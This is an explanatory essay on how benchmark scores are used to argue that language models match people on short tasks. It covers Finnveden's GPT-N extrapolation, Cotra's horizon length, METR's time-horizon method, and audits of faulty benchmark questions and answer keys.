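# Inferring human-level performance on short tasks from language benchmark scores

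## How a test score becomes a claim about human parity

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. People often answer the same questions, and their average score is compared with the model's. Language models now score near the maximum on many benchmarks, often above the published human average. They may well match people at reading, reasoning and recalling facts on some tasks that take a person only seconds or minutes. But inferring this from a benchmark score takes several steps, and any one of them can fail even if the others hold.

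### Items, chance and few-shot testing

Researchers call a single question an item, and most items are short. In one item from WinoGrande, a test of pronouns, Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school", and the test-taker has to work out that "he" is Robert. In one from DROP, a reading test, the test-taker has to calculate how many dollars above its high estimate of $12 million a painting sold for, given a passage that puts the sale at $16.3 million. In entailment tests, the test-taker decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. One text in ANLI, a hard test of this kind, defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat as opposed to fighting at range, so the correct label for the claim that they are good for both is "contradicted".

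Accuracy is the percentage of items a test-taker gets right. It means little without the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. Chance is 50% on WinoGrande, which offers two names to choose from, and about 33% on ANLI, which has three labels. It is close to zero on DROP, where the test-taker has to produce the number.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items with four options each, so random guessing would score 25% on average. A model gets 910 right, a score of 91%. A group of people who answer the same items under stated conditions average 89%, which is the human baseline. The model is two points ahead, but some of the lead may be luck. A different thousand items would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error of the model's score is about 0.9 points.

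A score also depends on how the model was prepared for the test. For years the usual way to get a high score was fine-tuning, or training the model further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of the tested task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead used few-shot testing on OpenAI's GPT-3. They put some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt before the new item and left the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. For multiple-choice items, the testers compute the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the text and count the most probable option as its answer, so the model does not have to name a letter. They usually calculate this probability per token (a word or piece of a word) to avoid penalizing long options.

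Their worry about fine-tuning bears directly on parity. A fine-tuned model can pick up quirks of one dataset, so a nominally human-level score may exaggerate how well it does the underlying task. A few dozen examples leave less room for that. Brown and colleagues also thought that testing with one example, or sometimes none, made the fairest comparison with people, who can often start on a task from a brief instruction. How much this choice matters depends on the test, as some of their results show (all figures are percentages):

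| Test | Chance | No examples | One example | Few-shot | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (pick the right ending) | 25 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 95.6 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50 | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 94.0 |
| SAT analogies | 20 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 57 |

On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, GPT-3's best scores were about 16 points below human scores. On 374 analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, whether it reached human level depended on how many examples the testers put in the prompt. It scored below the average college applicant with no examples, slightly above with one, and eight points above with a full set.

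### Finnveden's question

OpenAI trained eight models for the experiment, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. In a December 2020 post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden asked how the scores would change if models kept growing. He used eleven categories of task: translation, factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, text completion, pronouns, analogies, ANLI, arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests.

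To put the scores on one scale, Finnveden rescaled each so that chance became 0 and the best possible score became 1. Where he had a human score, he assumed the best possible score was about 5% above it. On the invented test, this puts the maximum near 94%, and the model's 91% becomes (91 − 25) / (94 − 25), or about 0.96. With a maximum of 100%, it would be 0.88. How close a model seems to the maximum therefore depends partly on a guess about what the maximum is, and Finnveden called his own guess for translation somewhat arbitrary.

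He then plotted the rescaled scores against each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Earlier research had found that loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and computation, so loss can serve as a proxy for scale. Scores in most categories rose at similar rates. Arithmetic and unscrambling scores stayed flat among the small models and then rose sharply, and only the full-size GPT-3 made any progress on ANLI. He extended the curves and guessed that scores close to the best attainable would more likely than not require five or six orders of magnitude more training computation.

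Finnveden would have been far more impressed by a single model that reached the human score on almost all of the benchmarks, with at most 100 examples of each, than by a fine-tuned model that reached it on one. The fine-tuned model would not have impressed him much, because models often do well on a benchmark by exploiting statistical regularities that nobody had noticed. A model that sees at most 100 examples has little chance to learn those regularities. Success across so many tests would also suggest that the model could do plenty of other tasks with equally few examples, including some that people get paid for. He expected that developers could quite easily adapt such a system to customer service or the routine parts of an assistant's job. He did not expect high scores to give much direct evidence about making long plans, understanding particular people deeply or coming up with new scientific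 ideas.

This led him to ask how near-optimal scores on these benchmarks compare with human-level performance on tasks with a horizon of one token, the central question of the post. In such tasks, a single token is enough to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a forecast of when AI might transform society, Cotra (2020) assumed that a network needs about the same number of parameters for short horizons as for long ones, and that a longer horizon only multiplies the computation needed for training. If that is right, a benchmark-based estimate of how large a model must be to equal people at one-token tasks is also an estimate of the size it needs for tasks that take days.

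### The inference in five premises

The inference from a benchmark score to parity with people on short tasks needs five premises, which Finnveden did not set out as a list.

1. **The score is near the ceiling.** The ceiling is the highest score that a faultless system could get, given that some answer keys are wrong and some items ambiguous. If 91% is close to it, most of the 90 lost points are the test's fault. If the ceiling is 100%, all 90 are real mistakes.
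2. **The human baseline is fair.** The people behind the 89% understood the task, made an effort, and were the right people to compare the model with.
3. **The score reflects the ability.** The model gets pronoun items right by some means that would also work on pronouns outside the test. It has not memorised the answers or found a giveaway in the wording.
4. **The items are not selected for or against models.** Nobody built the test by keeping what models get wrong, or by dropping it.
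5. **The tested tasks represent the untested ones.** What holds for pronouns, entailment and the rest also holds for the short tasks that no benchmark covers.

The premises about the ceiling, the baseline, the ability and the items all concern a single test. If they hold, the model does that task about as well as people do. Extending the claim to other tasks requires the premise about untested tasks, which the 1,000 items cannot establish, no matter how much care goes into them.

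Finnveden's argument uses the breadth of tasks to rely less on the premise about ability. He thought that if a model could solve enough different tasks, each from a few examples, it would no longer matter exactly how it did so. He has a point, since a trick that works on every reading task anyone has thought of is hard to distinguish from reading. But the argument then depends even more on the tests being varied enough, which is again the premise about untested tasks.

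### Score parity and human equivalence

"Human-level" can mean score parity or human equivalence. A model reaches score parity when its average score equals or exceeds the human baseline. Human equivalence requires that the model could replace a person at the task itself, including on unusual cases. A model that scores 91% against a human baseline of 89% has reached score parity by definition, but it may not have reached human equivalence.

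The model missed 90 items and the average person missed 110, but the model would get the same score whether its 90 were items that most people also miss or items that nearly everyone gets right. In the second case, an employer who gave the task to the model would get fewer mistakes than from a person, but stranger ones.

In the discussion under Finnveden's post, a researcher in natural language processing argued that when people disagree about an ambiguous item, they usually have reasons, because they interpret the sentence differently or apply the instructions differently. Averaging treats these differences as noise. A model that guesses one of the plausible answers is then hard to tell from a person, even if it is insensitive to all the reasons behind the person's choice. Human equivalence would require sensitivity to those reasons.

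Finnveden agreed that beating people on every question anyone could devise is much harder than beating their average, but he doubted that the difference matters much in practice. He argued that people and neural networks differ so much in design that each is bound to be worse at something, and that by the time models are better at everything, they will be vastly better at most things. His example was chess, where computers beat the best human players in the 1990s but teams of a human and a computer still did better than computers alone. Someone who required superiority in every position would therefore have dated the computers' victory at least twenty years too late. This seems right to me as a point about forecasting, because models that do most things better will change an economy, and a few odd failures will not delay that for long. It is less useful for judging whether a model can take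 over a particular job, because the unusual cases may be the reason a person is needed.

A model can also match human scores while scoring well below the maximum. GPT-3 beat the average applicant on the analogies but got more than a third of them wrong. This is one reason to ask about near-optimal scores, as Finnveden did, as well as whether models outscore humans.

### Why benchmark parity may come too early or too late

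Finnveden saw two main reasons why near-optimal scores might not coincide with real parity on short tasks, and they pull in opposite directions.

Models could reach near-optimal scores before they match people on short tasks in general, because the benchmarks cover only a small fraction of those tasks. A model might reach the top in all eleven categories and still do worse than people on untested tasks. The tests also cover only language, while people recognise images and sounds just as quickly. This gap troubled him less, since other systems could already turn pictures and speech into text fairly well, and a model that matched people only when given text would still be very useful.

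Claims of human parity could also come too late, because researchers retire the benchmarks that models have beaten and write new ones around the remaining weaknesses. After enough rounds of this, the surviving tests may consist of narrow puzzles that rarely come up in real use, and a model could keep failing them long after it had matched people at nearly everything else. Finnveden did not think the benchmarks of 2020 had reached this point, but he thought they might soon.

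On balance, he judged that near-optimal scores would somewhat underestimate the difficulty of full parity at a horizon of one token, because a model would probably top the benchmarks before it matched people across short tasks in general. His estimate of the model size needed for parity leaned slightly high, because it assumed that researchers would only scale up models like GPT-3 and show them a few examples. Researchers who cared about the goal might find a much better method within a few years. He did not quantify either correction, and he was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent quantity.

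## What counts as a short task

Finnveden asked about tasks with a horizon of one token. A benchmark item takes a person seconds or minutes, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, now publishes "time horizons" of many hours. These numbers are not on the same scale, because Cotra's horizon measures how soon training gives useful feedback, while METR's measures how long people need for the tasks that a model can do. A claim that a model matches people on short tasks therefore means different things depending on which measure it uses.

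### How soon feedback arrives

Cotra introduced effective horizon length to estimate what training would cost. Training makes many small changes to a network's parameters, and it works only if we can tell which changes help. Effective horizon length is the average amount of data a model has to process before we can tell, with a given confidence, whether a change made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, roughly the time a person would need to take in the same data. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* traces the idea of AI horizons back to her definition.

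GPT-3's horizon is a single token, because each prediction can be checked immediately against the next word of the real text. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden put this at about a quarter of a second of human reading. He contrasted it with meta-learning, where a system has to learn how to learn, and it may take several days of data to tell whether a strategy works. He guessed that the horizon for such a task might be 100,000 times longer. These figures are rough, since 100,000 quarter-seconds is only about seven hours, not several days.

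Cotra distinguished short, medium and long horizons. Her examples of short-horizon work include customer service, booking appointments, copy-editing, tracking down citations and finding errors in code, all of which take much longer than producing a token. A call with a customer takes minutes, but it is soon clear whether the customer got what they wanted.

The inference from benchmarks concerns tasks that a person can finish, and someone can judge, within seconds or minutes. Benchmark items meet this condition almost automatically, because each answer can be checked against a key immediately. Other tasks may be short in only one of these respects. A translator may work all day on sentences that a reader could check one at a time, so a full day's work has a short horizon. A shop owner can write the subject line of an advertising email in ten seconds and then need weeks of replies to learn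 whether it beats the old one.

Finnveden had reason to doubt that horizon length is a coherent quantity. Cotra defines it as an amount of data but measures it in seconds, and her formula for training computation uses seconds per training sample. Some readers of her forecast concluded that horizon length describes a way of training, in which case GPT-3 would have a horizon of one token whatever people used it for. Others replied that it has to describe the task, because nothing else in Cotra's model could explain why a forecaster would want a later date for a human-level personal assistant than for human-level summarising, even if both start from the same training on text.

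The two readings of horizon length agree for a network that learns a single task from scratch, the case Cotra modelled. They differ for language models, which learn from feedback on each token and then do tasks that last minutes. If horizon length describes training, any score of a GPT-style model is evidence about a one-token horizon. If it describes the task, a reading question has a horizon of at least one whole answer, and Finnveden's benchmarks measure performance at a longer horizon than the one he asks about.

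### People against models at predicting one token

The most literal one-token task is predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to do this on random passages of web text. The participants were staff and advisers of the AI safety lab Redwood Research or members of a Facebook group. At each step, they typed the token they thought most likely to come next and then saw the correct one.

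Over 18,530 guesses, the players guessed the correct token 29% of the time. GPT-3 got 56% on the same text, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Models are trained to assign a probability to every possible token rather than to name one favourite, and their performance is usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the predictor is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, so the researchers inferred them from comparisons. Each player saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the true one and one that the small model GPT-2 had proposed, and stated how likely each was to be correct.

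If r(x, y) is how many times likelier the player thinks token x is than the true token y, the player's probability for y is

P(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all tokens, including y itself. Someone who finds one rival twice as likely as the true token, another half as likely and the rest impossible gives the true token 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.5), or about 29%. The full sum would need 50,000 questions per passage. The researchers asked only about tokens that GPT-2 proposed, and weighted each answer by how likely GPT-2 was to propose that token.

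Shlegeris and colleagues concluded from 1,640 comparisons by 54 people that people do worse on perplexity than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Their abstract names GPT-2-large as a model that beats people, but the perplexity test used only GPT-2's small and medium versions and a tiny model of their own. The estimate is rough because it rests on 120 passages, players could choose only from eleven fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to follow. People may also have done poorly partly because they are bad at putting numbers on their own confidence.

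Critics' deeper objection was that the model receives tokens directly, while a person has to read a screen, deliberate and type. The brain may predict language far better than a person can report, and on this view the only fair test is what people do with language, such as reading or proofreading. The accuracy data partly support the objection, since the gap between people and the model shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words. Defenders of the comparison answered that a calculator also receives its numbers directly, and people still rely on it for sums.

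The literal reading of Finnveden's question fails whether or not the contest between people and models is fair. If it is fair, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters had already passed people at a horizon of one token. Yet a year later the far larger GPT-3 still clearly trailed people at choosing the right ending for a text, and in 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues still described models as generally considered below human level at answering questions. If, as Cotra assumes, a network needs about as many parameters for long horizons as for short ones, a model of GPT-2's size would also have been large enough for work that takes days, which nobody believes. If the contest is unfair, people and models can only be compared on tasks such as reading and answering, which leads back to benchmarks. The inference therefore has to use tasks as long as a whole answer.

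### Timing people with METR

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 range from one-minute tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, to software projects of up to 30 hours. The last seven are research problems that take eight hours each.

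Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the longer tasks, and the researchers estimated the lengths of 21 that had no human times. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person 10 minutes and another 40 counts as 20. The usual set-up added seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which would have made up most of the measured time on the shortest tasks. METR's own staff therefore did those in a web app that stopped the clock when they chose an answer.

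How long a short task takes depends partly on how it is presented. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. The length also depends on who does the task. A bug in one of METR's own code repositories took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and an outside contractor 81. Across the tasks they compared, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. METR's horizons therefore reflect how long tasks take a newcomer.

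Each model then tries every task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

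Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon lies 2.3 halvings below an hour, at 12 minutes. Real models show a similar ratio: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The rest of this model's curve runs as follows:

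| Human time | 15 seconds | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 99% | 97% | 91% | 80% | 50% | 23% |

GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time a task takes a human helps predict whether a model will succeed, but many other factors matter too.

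The curve predicts success rates close to 100% for recent models on tasks of a few minutes. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the average slope, this implies about 97% success on five-minute tasks, and between 94% and 99% across the interval. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon would imply about 99% success on five-minute tasks.

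These percentages are calculated from the formula, not counted from actual successes. The formula's predicted success rate approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, so it cannot represent a model that fails 3% of easy tasks for odd reasons, however short they are. Kwa and colleagues also saw a jump in success between tasks under a minute and longer ones, which a smooth curve misses. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks.

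Errors in the human completion times probably make models look less successful on short tasks than they are. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one rough correction lowers the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30% and raises 80% horizons by about 20%, though the right correction could be zero in both cases. Bringing the two horizons closer together steepens the curve of success against task length, which raises the implied success rate of a model like Opus 4.5 on five-minute tasks.

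### Turning benchmark scores into minutes

All of METR's tasks involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applies the method to other benchmarks to see how far the results carry over. Many published results give only an overall percentage, which is not enough to fit both the horizon h and the slope β. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the score. For multiple-choice questions, it also accounted for guessing, with a one-in-four chance of a correct guess when there are four options.

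Suppose each of the invented test's 1,000 items takes a person one minute. Correcting for guesses turns the model's 91% into 88%, the same figure that Finnveden's rescaling gives with a maximum of 100%. That is odds of about 7.3 to one, which at a slope of 0.6 puts the horizon 3.3 doublings above one minute, at ten minutes. The same calculation gives a little under eight minutes for the human score of 89%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed slope. At 0.25, below which METR considers the link between time and difficulty too weak to use, the model's horizon would be more than four hours.

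Estimates of how long tasks take humans are often rough. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from a competition mathematics set and got 24 right. For a coding benchmark, he relied on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

With data up to the spring of 2025, METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a minute or two. METR later put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Models have improved since, but the spread shows that calling a task "short" doesn't establish that a model can do it reliably. A model that could easily answer a two-minute science question might complete a two-minute task requiring a mouse only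 about half the time.

On some benchmarks, the time a human needs hardly predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos lasting half an hour to an hour. Video length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer, however, since they can skip to the relevant scene. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is a bigger problem for the inference. Weaker models did worse on the questions that took experts longer, but METR found that this link faded as scores neared the maximum, so its method of converting scores to a time horizon gives no reliable estimate for near-optimal scores.

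### Inferring human time from the models

Timing people is slow and expensive, so *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid it on new benchmarks. It uses item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, which estimates each question's difficulty from who gets it right. Its version gives each model an ability θ, and each task a difficulty b and a discrimination a (how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones). A model's chance of success on a task is σ(a × (θ − b)).

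Difficulty on this scale has no unit, but it can be converted to human time using METR's tasks, whose human times were known. A straight line relating the logarithm of human time to difficulty (b) accounted for 81% of the variation, with each extra point of difficulty corresponding to about 2.26 times as much human time. The line then gives an estimated human time for any task that enough models have attempted.

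Liu and colleagues checked BRIDGE's predictions on Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles with recorded human solving times. About 92% of the predictions fell between half and twice the recorded time, though they had left out every puzzle that no model solved. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, asked to estimate the times from the puzzle descriptions, consistently guessed too high. For models released up to 2025, BRIDGE gives a best 50% horizon of around two hours, doubling about every six months. This is in line with METR's findings, but the two results are not fully independent because Liu and colleagues calibrated their scale on METR's tasks.

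BRIDGE has a more serious limit for judging parity with people, because it assumes that tasks that are hard for models take people a long time. If people solved a pronoun puzzle in five seconds but most models failed it, BRIDGE would class the puzzle as a long task, and the failure would not count as one on a short task. The method can extend METR's trend to new benchmarks, but it cannot identify short tasks on which models are unusually bad, and those tasks are needed to tell whether a model that matches human scores is also equivalent to humans.

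### Ability relative to a time limit

In 2023, Richard Ngo proposed defining general ability relative to a time limit. As Kwa and colleagues report the idea, a "one-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month of working hours for the task. By the same pattern, a one-minute AGI would outperform most knowledgeable people who had one minute. This is close to the claim that benchmark scores are used to support. It is a demanding claim because the system has to outperform these people on most tasks that fit into a minute, including tasks that no benchmark contains.

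METR measures how long tasks can get before an AI system's success rate falls below 50%, whereas Ngo sets a time limit and compares how well people and the system do within it. Ngo's standard therefore depends on human performance. If most people fail a task when given a minute, a system can meet the standard by failing slightly less often. The time limit mainly constrains people, because their results keep improving with more time. AI Futures Project notes that extra time does not help an AI system with a task beyond its horizon.

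METR's data allow a rough comparison between people and models on software tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits one curve to people's success rates and another to a model's, and defines the model's horizon as the task length at which the curves cross. GPT-5's curve stays above the human one for tasks up to about four and a half hours long, nearly twice its 50% horizon. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for 50% horizons over the same period.

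The people in METR's data were easy to outperform, however. Their pay rewarded guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to another task. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the group's 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, a figure they consider artificially low, although METR was paying for up to eight hours per task. But on the shortest tasks, which METR's staff did themselves, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or about 95%, so a model can beat them by only about five percentage points.

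## How close a score is to the best attainable

Five points is also the margin that Finnveden allowed above the human score when he guessed the best score attainable on a benchmark. His normalised score, (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance), is 0.88 for the invented model if the ceiling is 100%, and 0.96 if it is 94%, as his margin implies. That leaves 0.12 to gain in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so a forecaster who extends a curve towards the ceiling would see almost three times as much room for improvement in the first.

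Finnveden calls the normalisation in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* "quite rough", and his rule of thumb, that the best attainable score is five points above the human score, fails on some of GPT-3's benchmarks. People score 95.6% on HellaSwag, so the rule would put the best attainable score above 100%. College applicants averaged 57% on the analogies, which would make the best attainable score 62%, but GPT-3 got 65%. A human score depends on who took the test and how hard they tried, and neither affects the best attainable score.

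Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that nobody can measure the true upper limit for a task. But researchers can read the items, count the faulty ones and work out how many points they take off the score.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 invented items have a wrong key, and call the model's true accuracy t. On the other 940 items, its score is simply t. On an item with a wrong key, it gets the point only if it makes a mistake, and the same mistake as the key. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, the probability of this is (1 − t)/3. The expected score is then

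score = 0.94t + 0.06 × (1 − t)/3 = 0.92t + 0.02.

A faultless system has t = 1 and scores 94%, which is the ceiling. The model's 91% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 96.7%, and the average person's 89% to about 94.6%. This correction widens the model's lead only slightly, from 2 points to 2.2, but it makes a larger difference to the comparison of errors. Scored against the key, the model made 90 mistakes and the average person 110, so the model made 18% fewer. About 59 of the mistakes in each total are due to errors in the key. Excluding those leaves 31 for the model and 51 for the person, so the model made 40% fewer.

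This calculation assumes that the model cannot know the wrong keys, but its training text may have included the test with its answers, or the faulty textbook the answers came from. The next table shows the true accuracy behind the same 91% score if the model has learned some of the 60 wrong keys and treats the rest as before.

| Wrong keys learned | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 96.7% | 94.6% | 92.5% | 90.4% |

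A model that has learned 20 of the wrong keys is no better than people, and one that has learned all 60 is about four points worse. A model that scored well above 94% would have to be reproducing wrong keys, because correct answers alone can't produce a score that high. At 91%, we can't tell from the total which column applies.

On some faulty items, a system that makes no mistakes would lose less than a full point on average. If two options are equally right and the answer key lists only one, the system would choose the listed one about half the time. If a 1,000-item benchmark had 60 such items and no wrong keys, the ceiling would be 97%. To find the ceiling, an audit therefore has to establish what is wrong with each faulty item as well as how many there are.

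### Two audits

An error rate of 6% among a benchmark's questions is realistic. MMLU, for years the standard test of a model's general knowledge, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. The experts judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the answer key listed that option. They also compared each question with its original source when they could find it.

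More than 9% of the 5,700 questions had some fault. After adjusting for differences in subject size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. The fault rate varies widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had a fault, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. Many faults arose in copying questions from other sources. In chemistry, the end of a multi-line question sometimes became option A, and the original option D was lost. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without including it. Legal questions have answers based on American law but do not specify the country.

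Gema and colleagues also looked for signs that models had learned wrong answer keys. In the seven subjects with the most errors, they compared scores on faulty and sound questions. Models generally did worse on the faulty ones, as expected, but in professional law and formal logic they did about as well or better. The researchers took this as possible evidence of memorisation. The evidence is more convincing for formal logic, where many of the keys are wrong, than for law. A law question that doesn't name the country counts as faulty, but a model can still guess that it is about the United States and earn the point without having seen the key.

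The audit itself contains errors. Three annotators who independently judged the same questions agreed perfectly on which were faulty in formal logic, but in human sexuality their agreement was 0.64 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Another team later re-checked 100 of the mathematics questions and disagreed with the audit on one, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the 2024 models, was a poor substitute for the experts. Given relevant reference passages, it flagged 84% of the faulty questions but also many sound ones.

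Developers usually retire a test when scores level off at 90% to 95%, assuming that the remaining errors are the test's fault. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined samples from fifteen such tests to check this assumption and find out whether models are reliable on easy tests. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer if only the key was wrong and dropped the question if it was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. A score of 100% should be possible on the resulting "platinum" benchmarks.

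Some benchmark questions are faulty. One arithmetic problem changes the number of cow stalls from ten to twenty halfway through. A reading test includes the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" because a worker changed "is" to "isn't" to make an answerable question unanswerable. Up to 30% of the questions in the reading tests had problems, mostly because they allowed more correct answers than anyone could list.

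The developers' assumption was right for some tests and badly wrong for others. The table gives the average number of errors per model before and after the corrections.

| Test | Errors before | Errors after | Share due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 18.8 of 300 | 4.3 of 273 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10.1 of 300 | 5.2 of 274 | 48% |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 16.6 of 200 | 15.0 of 195 | 10% |

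Before the corrections, the average model scored about 94% on SVAMP and 92% on Winograd. SVAMP was roughly finished, but nine in ten errors on Winograd were real model mistakes, so models still had room to improve there. Someone who saw only the scores would probably have called both tests finished.

A model's error rate can match a benchmark's share of faulty questions even if many of its errors are on sound questions. The best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and Vendrow and colleagues found faults in about 5% of its questions, but about half of the models' errors in the re-checked sample were on sound questions. Models can also earn points on faulty questions, so the matching percentages don't show that the models have reached the best attainable score.

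These counts of faulty questions are minimums, because the researchers inspected only questions on which some model disagreed with the key. They would have missed a faulty question if every model had learned the key's wrong answer. A slower audit like that of Gema and colleagues can catch such errors, because people read every sampled question regardless of how the models answered.

Removing the faulty questions revealed some strange failures. In one pronoun question, someone who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, and it gets full of ink. Most models said "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Three models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first more than 85% of the time, sometimes after working out the order correctly. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus, got 737, and then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder.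 It made this error on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well no longer fail in these particular ways. Even then, the best model, OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting, made only 13 errors on the 2,752 text questions. But the failures were impossible to see in the old scores, because a few wrong answers of this kind look the same as errors caused by a wrong answer key.

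### Items with no single right answer

Correcting the answer key doesn't help when competent readers disagree. Bowman and Dahl distinguish careless labels and vague instructions from what they call legitimate disagreement, where people choose between reasonable readings. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some people, including regulators, have argued that a burrito is a sandwich.

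Ambiguous examples are common in entailment tests. Bowman and Dahl cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that 20% of the examples across several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous. In Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 36% of annotators' short answers differed significantly from the majority's.

When sentences are ambiguous, a model can outscore people without understanding the sentences any better. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 invented items split people 60 to 40, and that the answer key records the majority's reading. Someone who gets the other 800 right and answers these 200 according to their own reading will match the key on about 120 of them, for a score of 92%. A model that always picks the more common reading scores 100%. The eight-point gap arises because the person gives their own reading, while the model predicts the majority's. Bowman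 and Dahl warn that this could produce misleading reports of superhuman performance.

They had in mind models that learn the usual answers from thousands of training examples. Few-shot testing gives a model less opportunity to learn them, but may not remove the problem, because a language model has already been trained to predict what people write. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists five ways an imitator can do better than the people it imitates. The first comes from this kind of noise, because a model can be consistent where people's answers vary.

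The ceiling on such a test therefore depends on what we want from a faultless system. If it should predict the majority's answer, the ceiling is 100%. If it should read each sentence as one careful person would, the ceiling is 92%, and a higher score reflects skill at predicting the majority. That skill can be useful, for example to a company that wants its assistant to take a request the way most customers would mean it, but it is less useful to customers who meant something else.

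The natural language processing researcher who commented on Finnveden's post thought the highest score on this kind of dataset is best understood as a noise ceiling, the point beyond which the data can't be used to tell better models from worse ones. Finnveden had treated that score as the highest possible performance on the task. The researcher believed that fine-tuned models had probably more or less reached the noise ceiling on two large entailment datasets by 2020, although people who experimented with such models for five minutes found them inconsistent on easy examples.

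His argument fits what happened on the retired tests. The corrected questions separated models that had looked equally good. On the text questions, o1 made 13 errors, while Mistral Small, the weakest model, made 275. On Winograd, however, scores had levelled off well below the noise ceiling, even though only 5 of the 200 questions were bad. So a plateau may mean that the questions can't measure further improvement, or that current models share a weakness, and the only way to tell is to read the questions.

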